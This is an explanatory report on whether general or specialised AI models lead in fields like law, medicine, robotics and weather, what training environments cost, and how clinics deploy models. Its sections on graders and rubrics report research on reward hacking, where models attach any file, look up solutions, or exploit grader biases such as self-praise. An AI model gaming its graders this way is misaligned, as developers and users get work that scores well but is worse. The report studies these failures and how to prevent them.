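In 2023 companies built models specifically for finance and medicine, and general models soon overtook them. If skill carried over poorly between fields, one might expect the specialized models to have stayed ahead in their own professions.

Bloomberg, which sells financial data, built BloombergGPT with 50 billion weights and a training collection that was about half financial text. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, showed that it beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. GPT-4 came out the same month, and Li, Chan and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023). On a test that requires calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. OpenAI had almost certainly used far more computing power, so this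 was not a fair comparison of general and financial training. Financial text helped at a given size, but greater size and broader training helped more.

Medicine followed a similar course. Med-PaLM, Google's medical adaptation of its general model PaLM, scored 67.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its successor, Med-PaLM 2, scored 86.5% in May 2023. Six months later, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft reached 90.2% with GPT-4 in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). GPT-4 made over a quarter fewer errors than Med-PaLM 2, without being fine-tuned for medicine.

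Their method, Medprompt, has three steps. For each exam question, a program first finds the most similar practice questions. It then shows GPT-4 these questions along with reasoning that GPT-4 had earlier written for them and that led to the right answer. Finally, GPT-4 answers the exam question several times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the program takes the most common answer. Medprompt therefore used medical data in the prompt rather than training it into the weights. The Microsoft group later found that OpenAI's o1-preview, a newer general model that reasons at length before answering, did better with a plain prompt than GPT-4 did with Medprompt.

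These comparisons used exam questions and short texts, on which general models now do well anyway, and the models differed in size and age. They show most clearly that a specialised model quickly becomes outdated if its makers can't retrain it as often as the leading companies release general ones.

### A legal model built on a general one

Since then, companies have often specialised a general model by changing the tools and instructions around it. OpenAI launched Astra for Law in September 2026 and later rebuilt it on GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* describes the product as a configuration of that model. The configuration adds a search index of more than 310 million web addresses, including almost all published US precedents, and instructions for researching a question, weighing the legal authorities and writing the answer.

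On Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's legal benchmark, Astra for Law earned full credit on 25 of the 120 assignments (20.8%), and the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 18 (15.0%). Luck could account for some of this seven-assignment difference. Astra for Law also made half as many serious unsupported claims, 0.03 per assignment compared with 0.06, though both rates were low.

OpenAI's results on Harvey's own version of the benchmark separate two sources of progress:

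| System | Assignments that met every requirement |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra with the legal configuration | 16.2% |

The new general model added ten percentage points, and the legal configuration added 1.6. A law firm that had used the previous general model with a perfect set of legal instructions might therefore have gained more by switching to the new one. But the new model's gain isn't necessarily transfer from other fields, because OpenAI has a research team for legal work and may have included legal tasks in the general model's training.

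Configuration matters more when the model has to find the law itself. In September, OpenAI tested the legal and ordinary versions of GPT-6 Astra on 200 US legal research questions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law* reports that the legal version passed 54% of them and the ordinary version, with only web search, passed 38.7%. A better search index helps less on Harvey's assignments because they come with a file of documents.

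Some companies still think a separate legal model is worth building. Thomson Reuters, which owns one of the largest collections of legal material, is developing its own and already uses it to review documents. A smaller model may be cheaper for this work, where a firm asks the same few questions about thousands of contracts. But it would have to stay ahead of general models that improve several times a year, and BloombergGPT could not do that.

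### Robots

Controlling a robot seems much further from a language model's training than law is, yet general models now compete with systems built for it. *RoboDojo* (2026) introduces a benchmark for robot systems meant to handle many different tasks. It covers simulated and real robots and includes training data that developers can use to prepare their systems for the skills it tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on the benchmark, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. The model controlled a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, and Anthropic reports that it beat other general models run the same way and most systems built specifically for robots.

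Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress in robotics, including on robot tasks for which the company never explicitly trained the model. This is some of the best evidence that skill transfers to a distant field, though training on images and computer-aided design may have helped.

Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how GPT-6 Astra briefly took first place in RoboDojo, whose simulated part has 42 tasks. Astra excelled at tasks that needed knowledge or reasoning, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. It struggled with precise movements, such as inserting tubes into a rack, where the best specialised systems did better. Because the ranking averages results across tasks, a few more precision tasks could have put a different system first.

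Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports similar results from a test in which nine general models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot while a separate program kept it balanced. All nine steered it perfectly through a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit.

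The balancing program is itself a specialised system. In tests of earlier models, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that a general model could not control a humanoid robot without a pretrained program for the robot's movements. However, a general model could sometimes walk a four-legged robot slowly through a maze by writing and downloading its own tools.

Some of the weakness comes from how the model is connected to the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright using real robot arms. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes and an average AI cost of $164. New controls let it send several commands at once and adjust the robot's speed. The same model then succeeded every time, in a median of four minutes and at a cost of about $13, which is still too expensive for a factory.

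This helps explain why companies still use purpose-built systems. In February 2026, Epoch AI found that robots in commercial use were doing fairly simple tasks, such as warehouse picking and delivery, that purpose-built systems already did well. For harder tasks, developers still had to fine-tune broad robot models on data from the specific task.

### Storms, proteins and chess

In some fields, such as hurricane forecasting, general models are not yet serious competitors to specialized ones. Google DeepMind's hurricane model is one of the best tools the US National Hurricane Center has. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026) compares the model with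 the center's official forecasts for the first part of the 2026 season. The model predicted storms' paths up to 30% better at five days and their strength about as well.

DeepMind trained an earlier version on decades of reconstructed global weather and records of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Very little of this information exists as text. A general model may have been trained on every hurricane textbook, but they don't contain the pressure and wind at each point of the atmosphere on thousands of past days.

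AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, also learns from data that isn't written in sentences. It takes in a protein's sequence of building blocks and the sequences of related proteins from other species (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). If two blocks touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, because otherwise the protein might stop working. Paired changes are therefore clues to which parts are close together. AlphaFold learned to turn these clues into three-dimensional positions by training on structures that biologists had already determined by experiment.

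General models have begun to work in this area. Claude Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, accurately predicted 28 of 34 virus protein shells, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. An agent can do this by running specialised software, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model itself has learned to predict how proteins fold. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes how coding agents use biological design tools to carry out a researcher's general instructions. It also notes that specialised models were still better than broader ones at predicting gene expression (how active a gene is), although fine-tuning might close this gap.

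Biologists seem to want both kinds of system. Tara Abrishami's October 2026 analysis, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using language models, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. A biologist can predict a structure with AlphaFold and then use Claude to write the analysis code and correct the English, so the finding isn't evidence that language models are replacing AlphaFold. Acknowledgements are also an imperfect measure, because some authors probably don't mention using a chatbot.

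Chess shows that a specialised system can outperform general models without using a different kind of neural network. In August 2025, general models played a chess tournament organised by Kaggle, a Google platform for AI competitions. Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, estimated the rating of the winner, OpenAI's o3, at around 1,200, about the level of a casual club player. Newer models may play much better, but chess programs have played better than any human for two decades.

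In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, only on chess. It had 270 million weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's. The researchers had the chess engine Stockfish estimate how good the possible moves were in each position from 10 million games. The network learned to reproduce these estimates and reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, without looking ahead. A transformer can therefore play excellent chess if it gets enough of the right training. General models play worse partly because their developers have little reason to provide that training, since an agent that needs a good chess move can run Stockfish.

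### What makes a field suit a specialised system

These cases differ in several ways that could explain which type of system is ahead:

| Field | Main data | Practice without real-world trials | Scoring | Stronger system in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Text | Easy | Exact | General |
| Law | Text | Only with prepared cases | Partly a matter of judgement | General, with legal search and instructions |
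| Robot arms | Images and movements | Imperfect simulators | Exact for simple tasks | General for reasoning, specialised for precision |
| Hurricanes | Measurements on a grid | Past storms | Exact, after a few days | Specialised |
| Protein structure | Sequences and 3D positions | Known structures | Close to exact, after an experiment | Specialised |
| Chess | Board positions | Perfect simulator | Exact | Specialised |

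Differences in the type of data seem to explain the results best. General models lead in fields where text contains most of what a specialist needs to know. When a field relies on measurements instead, a developer has to collect them and usually has to design a network that can process them. The developer may then have little reason to train that network on unrelated text as well.

Exact scoring helps both general and specialised systems, so it doesn't by itself determine which will do better in a field. Mathematics and chess both have exact scoring, but general models lead in mathematics and specialised programs lead in chess. Exact scoring favours a specialised system mainly when a simulator can also produce endless practice, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. The developer can then use the whole training budget to improve one score, without starting from human text.

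Whether a field needs its own model also depends partly on how much its questions vary. AlphaFold always turns sequences into a structure, and a hurricane model always turns today's weather into a forecast. Lawyers' questions vary, and a contract may depend on tax, accounting or how a factory works. A model trained only on law would miss these points, and its developer couldn't list them all in advance.

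A field can need its own model because a general model is too slow or expensive, even if it is accurate enough. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, an earlier DeepMind weather model that predicts 227 quantities at about a million points around the world, or 236 million numbers for every six hours of weather. If Fable 5.2 wrote these numbers at three tokens each, it would need about 700 million tokens. At Anthropic's price of $40 per million tokens, that would cost roughly $28,000 for six hours and more than $1 million for a ten-day forecast. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

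A general model would normally run GraphCast and explain the forecast to whoever had to decide about an evacuation. It may not matter much to the user that the general model can't do the forecasting itself. But someone still has to build the specialised system, and a general model can't use one in fields where none exists.

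## What does it cost to train and test a model for a new field?

A first round of training for a new profession seems to cost between several hundred thousand and several million dollars. The money pays for computing power and for a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with tasks and a grader. Developers can test a model in the same kind of environment if they keep the test tasks out of training.

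Most fields don't yet have a good public test. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* covers 29 public agent benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Across these benchmarks, only 208 of 923 US occupations had a task with at least five prompts. Mercor sells tests and training data, so it benefits from pointing out the gap. The map also can't include the private tests that AI companies use.

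### Building an environment step by step

US hospitals often need an insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving an expensive treatment. A staff member finds the evidence in the patient's record, fills in a form on the insurer's website, attaches the doctor's notes and records the result. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind of work, and a training environment would need the same parts.

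Building a benchmark starts with choosing the tasks. Experts defined the 135 tasks in *HealthAdminBench*, which cover prior authorisation, appeals against an insurer's refusal, and orders for medical equipment.

Next, they copy the software. A model in training makes thousands of mistakes, so it can't practise on real patients' records. Bedi and colleagues' test uses copies of four systems: a patient records system, two insurers' websites and a fax system. The copies have to behave like the originals, or the model will learn methods that fail in a real hospital.

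An expert then writes the brief and the files. Suppose the task is to get approval for a knee scan, and the insurer pays only if the patient has already tried six weeks of physiotherapy. The expert invents a patient, puts the proof in a physiotherapist's letter and adds irrelevant documents. The brief might ask the model only to get the scan approved, leaving it to find the insurer's rule.

The grader is a program that inspects the copied systems after each attempt. It might check whether the model chose the right form, attached the right letter and updated the patient's record. *HealthAdminBench* has 1,698 such checks, or about 13 per task. In April 2026 the best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, passed 82.8% of the checks but completed only 36.3% of the tasks. Many of the failures involved downloading a file from one system and attaching it in another, according to Stanford Medicine's *the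 1 trillion problem ai still cant yet solve* (2026), so a developer might add more practice at transferring files.

The builders also have to set the difficulty so that the model succeeds on some attempts and fails on others. In early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI companies and environment sellers for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Once the rate reaches about 70%, a developer might drop the task. To make the knee scan task harder, the expert could bury the letter in a longer file or add an outdated copy of the insurer's rules. If the model never succeeds, a second expert should try the task without seeing the solution, to check that it is possible.

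Finally, the builders look for ways a model could get a high score without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. If the grader checks only that the form has an attachment, the model may learn to attach any file. In programming tasks, models have looked up the solution in later versions of the code. The people Barber and Denain interviewed considered resistance to reward hacking the most important sign of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of checking.

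### Prices and volumes

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a copied website at about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, gave later figures in Sequoia Capital's summer 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task, early 2026 | Mostly $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
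| One task, summer 2026 | $50–$10,000 | Mercor, a seller (Sequoia Capital) |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price | Barber and Denain |

At these prices, 135 tasks and four copied systems like those in *HealthAdminBench* would cost about $110,000 to $1.5 million. Most of that is for the software, so adding tasks to an existing copy is fairly cheap.

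Expert time largely explains the price of a task. In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before any profit. He said Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to nearly 5,000 people working full time. He also said some leading AI companies might each buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 a task, one such order would cost $100 million a month, while Mercor's total revenue was running at about $170 million a month, so most tasks in these large orders probably cost much less than $2,000.

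The best figures on total spending also concern Mercor. A Chinese summary of its finances, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), gives revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026. About 91% came from AI model developers, and Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. The revenue includes sales of other training data as well as environments.

Each AI company's spending is harder to determine. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. But Wing VC, an investor, estimated in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic was actually spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. For comparison, Epoch AI's *company spending breakdown* puts Anthropic's spending on training compute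 in 2025 at $4.1 billion.

Sellers can reduce the price by selling the same environment to several customers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American companies sell about half a billion dollars' worth of training data to Chinese AI developers, including some environments that American developers also bought. It notes that environments lose value as models improve, which gives sellers a reason to find more customers quickly.

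### Can a cheap task waste expensive computing power?

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (2025), argued that AI companies should pay far more for each task. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments. They assumed that a model would soon use 500,000 tokens on an attempt and that a million tokens cost $15, the price of using Grok 4 at the time:

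- One attempt costs 0.5 × $15 = $7.50.
- If the model makes 64 attempts at each task, a training run costs 64 × $7.50 = $480 per task.
- If the developer uses the task in five runs, the total is 5 × $480 = $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues argue that a developer that spends $2,400 on computing power for a task shouldn't save a few hundred dollars on creating the task, because a bad task wastes the computing power too.

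Their conclusion depends on how much better the expensive tasks are. Suppose half of all $100 tasks are useless, compared with a tenth of $1,000 tasks. The cost per useful task is then

(price + computing cost) / share of tasks that are useful

If computing costs $2,400, this comes to $5,000 for the cheap tasks and about $3,800 for the expensive ones. If computing costs $240, it comes to $680 for the cheap tasks and about $1,400 for the expensive ones, so the cheap tasks are the better buy. The two are equal when computing costs about $1,000.

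The $2,400 estimate may be too high for many tasks, because token prices include the seller's profit and the average attempt may use far fewer than 500,000 tokens. Foody described a project in which Mercor trained GLM 4.7, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing power, or about $280 per task. A leading model would cost more to train.

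A developer can also have the model try each task a few times before a full training run. Eight attempts would cost $60 on Mechanize's assumptions and reveal many of the tasks that are too easy. They wouldn't reliably separate impossible tasks from very hard ones, and they wouldn't reveal a grader that accepts bad work. Such a grader can teach the model to do the job badly, which seems a stronger reason to pay for quality than the wasted computing power.

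Erdil and colleagues expected developers to pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. They were partly right. By summer 2026, some of Mercor's customers paid $2,000 for a legal task, and its most expensive tasks cost $10,000, but many tasks still cost much less.

### Grading work that has no exact answer

A program can check whether a model attached the right letter, but not whether an appeal against an insurer's refusal is persuasive. For work like this, developers often have a language model apply a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. The score is

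R = Σ wₖgₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the work meets it and 0 otherwise. A rubric for the appeal might give three points for citing the insurer's own rule, two for describing the treatment that failed and one for clear writing. A letter that does the first two but is hard to read would score 5/6, or 83%.

A model in training may learn to score higher with its grader instead of doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with another language model as the grader. Three stronger models from different companies then served as judges to check the grading. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising after the judges' scores had levelled off. Early in the medical training, the judges unanimously rejected 39% of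 the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit, and by the end they rejected 65%.

The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, wasn't accurate enough. It often gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for a claim the answer only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic. A better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistakes about a seventh as often, and the problem didn't grow during training. A grader can be cheap and still accurate enough, which may explain why Plesner and colleagues found that cheap graders worked nearly as well as expensive ones.

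The rubric itself can also be flawed. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the better grader on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, while less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. Experts can list the facts a good answer should contain much more easily than they can list all the ways it could mislead. The researchers don't claim to have proved that this imbalance caused the decline. They used language models as judges instead of doctors, and they work for Scale AI, which sells training data.

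Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the problem more directly by giving a grader known biases. They added half a point to the score of any answer with a certain feature, such as self-praise or favoured words. In six of eight experiments, the model learned to exploit the bias while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. On a medical test, the original model scored 42.8. It scored 47.4 after ordinary training and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

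The exploitation began after 68 to 478 training steps. It started later when the favoured feature was less common in good answers, probably because the model was slower to discover it. A developer who checks only early in training could therefore miss the problem.

Developers have several ways to limit reward hacking. Mercor has a model attempt a task ten times, and then people and AI agents check whether the scores make sense. *RubricArmor* (2026) presents a method for repairing a rubric before training starts. It also describes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model never trains twice on exactly the same rubric.

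### Can models build the environments themselves?

If models could build good environments, training and testing a model for a new field might cost very little. This already works well in programming. Kourabi and Patel describe an automatic process that started with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It kept a change only if at least one test failed before the change, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, each with a problem, a solution and a grader. Hospitals don't publish similar records of their insurance paperwork.

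*AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) avoids some of the grading problem for office work by deciding how to solve a task before creating its files. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether suppliers in Asia are meeting the company's standard this quarter. The system creates a table of 800 deliveries, of which 96 are relevant, and a policy that requires 90% to arrive on time. It then calculates from the table that 78 of the 96 arrived on time, or 81.25%, so the correct answer is that the suppliers fall short. It also adds traps, such as an 85% target for a different measure and a list that shows only 50 deliveries per page.

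Noronha and colleagues at Amazon put the cost of each task at $2 to $8, compared with an estimated $500 to $1,000 for one written by an expert. The cheaper tasks can also be difficult. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded less than 30% of the time on 39% of those from the harder of two settings, and on 21.5% of the expert-written tasks.

But automatically generated tasks can look difficult because they are broken. Before repairs, 57% of the tasks seemed this hard, and the researchers had to discard 70 of the original 350. People also inspected every remaining task, and the quoted cost doesn't include that work. The only training experiment used a small model, which got better at the system's own tasks.

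Other systems are cheaper still. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) compares methods that each used 2.3 to 2.9 million tokens to produce 100 verified environments from existing tasks. At $15 per million tokens, that is about 40 cents per environment. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), models recreate websites and write tasks with automatic checks. These websites could replace some of the $20,000 copies, although one researcher told Barber and Denain that many AI-written copies are too buggy to be useful.

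The best evidence that automatically built environments improve a model comes from *Agent-World* (2026), by researchers at Renmin University of China and ByteDance. Their system collected data from the web and built 1,978 environments. As the number used for training rose from zero to 1,978, a small model's average score on parts of three existing benchmarks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%. The gains slowed after about 500 environments.

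The environments may not account for all of the improvement. The 18.4% matches the original model's score, and the researchers trained their models to imitate 40,000 examples from another AI model before using the environments. Their larger model also scored only 13.3% on one of the benchmarks, where GPT-5.2 scored 53.1%. The result shows that automatic environments can help a weak model, but not that they can extend what a leading model can do.

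Foody thinks people will remain essential for this. If a model writes criteria for judging its own mistakes, he said, about half may be wrong, and training on them doesn't work. He makes exceptions for some programming tasks and for weaker models that learn from stronger ones. Foody sells experts' time, but his objection is plausible for work that depends on judgement. A program can hide a delivery rate in a table and then check a model's answer, but this method can't show whether an appeal would persuade an insurer.

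### Sharing environments and learning from real use

Developers may be able to reuse some of their work from one field in another. One copy of a records system can support hundreds of tasks, and a $300,000 copy used for 500 tasks would add $600 to the cost of each. Skills such as attaching files and searching long records are also useful far beyond hospitals. In Mercor's project, GLM 4.7's score on corporate law tasks rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, and Foody said the model also improved on tests without the same simulated files. Chetan Rane of Scale AI is more cautious, saying in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations".

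Real use is another source of training data. Kourabi and Patel think user data allowed Cursor and Windsurf, which make programming tools, to train competitive models without a large AI company's resources. A hospital's records could also show which documents staff attached and whether the insurer approved the treatment. These records would be more realistic than invented patients, but the hospital could use them only if it could protect patients' privacy.

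However, such records show only what people did. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who now sells datasets, points out in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* that even when a person's approach clearly worked, it is hard to know whether a different one would have worked too. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every approach the model tries, but an approval for the knee scan doesn't show whether the insurer would have accepted a shorter letter.

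### What it might cost to cover every occupation

Mercor's project allows a rough estimate of the cost of training for every field separately. If its 1,800 tasks had cost $2,000 each, the total including computing power would have been $4.1 million. Repeating this for all 923 US occupations would cost about $3.8 billion, slightly less than Anthropic spent on training compute in 2025. At ten hours per task, the experts would need about 17 million hours, or about 20 months at the rate Mercor reported for spring 2026.

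A leading company could afford this, but it might not get professional-standard work. After Mercor's training, GLM 4.7 still failed almost three-quarters of the corporate law tasks. Many occupations also involve physical work that models can't learn from copies of software. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years, over 25 times the estimate above, but he too has a financial interest in selling data.

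Money may not be the main limit on how quickly companies can train and test a model for a new field. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. For example, contractors may use a language model to write the tasks, and whoever checks the work has to catch this.

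## What does it take to put a model to work in a profession?

Before a capable model is useful to a hospital or a law firm, someone has to connect it to the organisation's records, test it on local cases, change how staff work and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Each organisation has to repeat much of this work, called deployment, because software, rules and habits differ.

### How much useful ability goes unused

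*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2026) estimated how much time chatbots could save in nearly every US occupation. It used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks. For each task, a language model playing a worker broke the task into steps and estimated how many minutes each step takes. It then saw a chatbot's answer to a typical request and estimated how many of those minutes the chatbot would save. For example, a programmer might save 25 of the 60 minutes it takes to design a workflow diagram, but only 8 of the 25 minutes spent discussing the design with colleagues. The researchers ran each simulation three times and used the median saving.

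A simulation estimated that in 46.6% of occupations, chatbots could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half of the tasks. An older method, which rates each task against a general list of AI abilities, estimated 68.7%. Its estimate is higher partly because it leaves out practical details. For example, it rated taking restaurant reservations as 80–100% automatable, while the simulation estimated a time saving of 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems can't update the waiting list or call a customer back.

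Wan and colleagues then compared their estimates with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. Of the 7,159 tasks on which a chatbot could save at least a quarter of the time, 79.4% had little or no recorded use. This figure probably overstates how much people neglect chatbots for these tasks. A task counted as little used if it made up less than 0.0025% of work conversations, but an even spread over all the tasks would have given each only about 0.0053%. A task could miss the threshold simply because few people do it, or because those who do it prefer ChatGPT.

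Physical work was the most common reason for small savings. The main obstacles that an organisation could address were privacy rules and proprietary software that a chatbot can't access. These findings are a language model's estimates, since the researchers didn't time any real workers, and they cover chatbots but not agents. Still, people who install AI in hospitals often face both obstacles.

### One deployment from start to finish

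Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how Penda introduced AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes. They argue that the main bottleneck in medical AI is now the "model-implementation gap" between what models can do and what happens in clinics, rather than the quality of the models. Several of them work for Penda or for OpenAI, which funded the study.

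Penda first looked for the right task. It already had automatic reminders for some common conditions, which had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But officers still made mistakes in the many cases the reminders didn't cover. Penda decided to have a model review the officers' work rather than diagnose patients itself. In the first version, released in February 2024, an officer had to click a button to get advice. Officers used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good suggestions, so Penda made the second version run automatically.

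Next, Penda and the supplier of its records software had to connect the model to patients' records. The hardest question was when to run the model. They first tried waiting until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In the final version, the model reviews the notes whenever the officer moves from one field to another. Testing also revealed a bug in which acknowledging one warning triggered another check, and sometimes another warning, before the officer had finished typing.

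The tool was allowed to advise but not to act. A green tick meant it had found no problem, and a yellow bell offered advice the officer could ignore. A red warning interrupted the officer, who had to acknowledge it but didn't have to follow it. Penda and OpenAI also needed approval for the study from an ethics committee and several Kenyan authorities, and they included only patients who had consented to the use of their data.

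Penda's quality team tested the first version on 100 randomly chosen local cases and found no harmful advice. Later tests with officers showed that the second version gave too many red warnings about incomplete medical histories. The missing questions were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the clinics' routine too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept the red warnings for missing vital signs, such as temperature. It also stopped the model from recommending tests that the clinics couldn't do. Penda made these changes by rewriting the model's instructions and examples, without retraining it, so it could later switch to a better model fairly easily.

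The clinics' routine had to change too. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, so the tool's advice came too late. Penda coached them to write during the visit. By watching officers at work, Penda also found that the tool slowed down when many people used it at once, and engineers cut the average wait to less than three seconds. Speed mattered so much that Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason longer before answering.

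Initial training wasn't enough to get officers to act on the warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For officers without the tool, the model ran in "shadow mode", recording its warnings without showing them, so Penda could compare the two groups. After a month, the share was only slightly lower among officers who could see the warnings. Penda then chose a respected officer in each clinic to help the others, offered personal coaching and told officers how they ranked among their colleagues. The share of unresolved warnings fell substantially.

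Officers made all the final decisions, so they remained responsible. The tool gave more than 8,000 responses a day, which Penda monitored, and Penda reviewed every case in which a patient came to harm.

### Did the patients do better?

Korom and colleagues compared visits to officers who had the tool with visits to officers who didn't, 39,849 in all. Independent doctors reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which group each belonged to. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. But the doctors could judge only what the officers had written, so some of the improvement may be in the record-keeping rather than the care.

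*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed 9,691 Penda patients for 14 days in 2025. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that the tool helped patients, but it didn't rule out a modest benefit.

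Failures were so rare that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, co-author Bilal Mateen said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). A few patients may benefit greatly without changing the average much. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until the tool prompted her to check his heart. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

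Officers with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but they ignored much of its advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of them safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The experts thought most of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Penda added no incentives to use the tool during the trial, so more coaching might have increased its effect.

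Running the model cost four cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. But the four cents don't include the cost of the engineers, the coaches or the doctors who audited the advice, and these people did most of the deployment work.

### What a second organisation can reuse

A £21 million programme in England's National Health Service (NHS) shows which of this work has to be repeated. NHS England began it in 2023 to bring AI for chest scans to 66 trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The tools were specialised, but a general model would have required most of the same steps. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) followed the programme through interviews, meetings and documents.

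NHS England expected the first trusts to start using AI in December 2023. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using it, and by June 2025, 43 were. Contracting alone took four to ten months longer than planned, according to Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study*. Some suppliers that lost out disputed the decisions or threatened legal action, and trusts couldn't always sign a joint contract.

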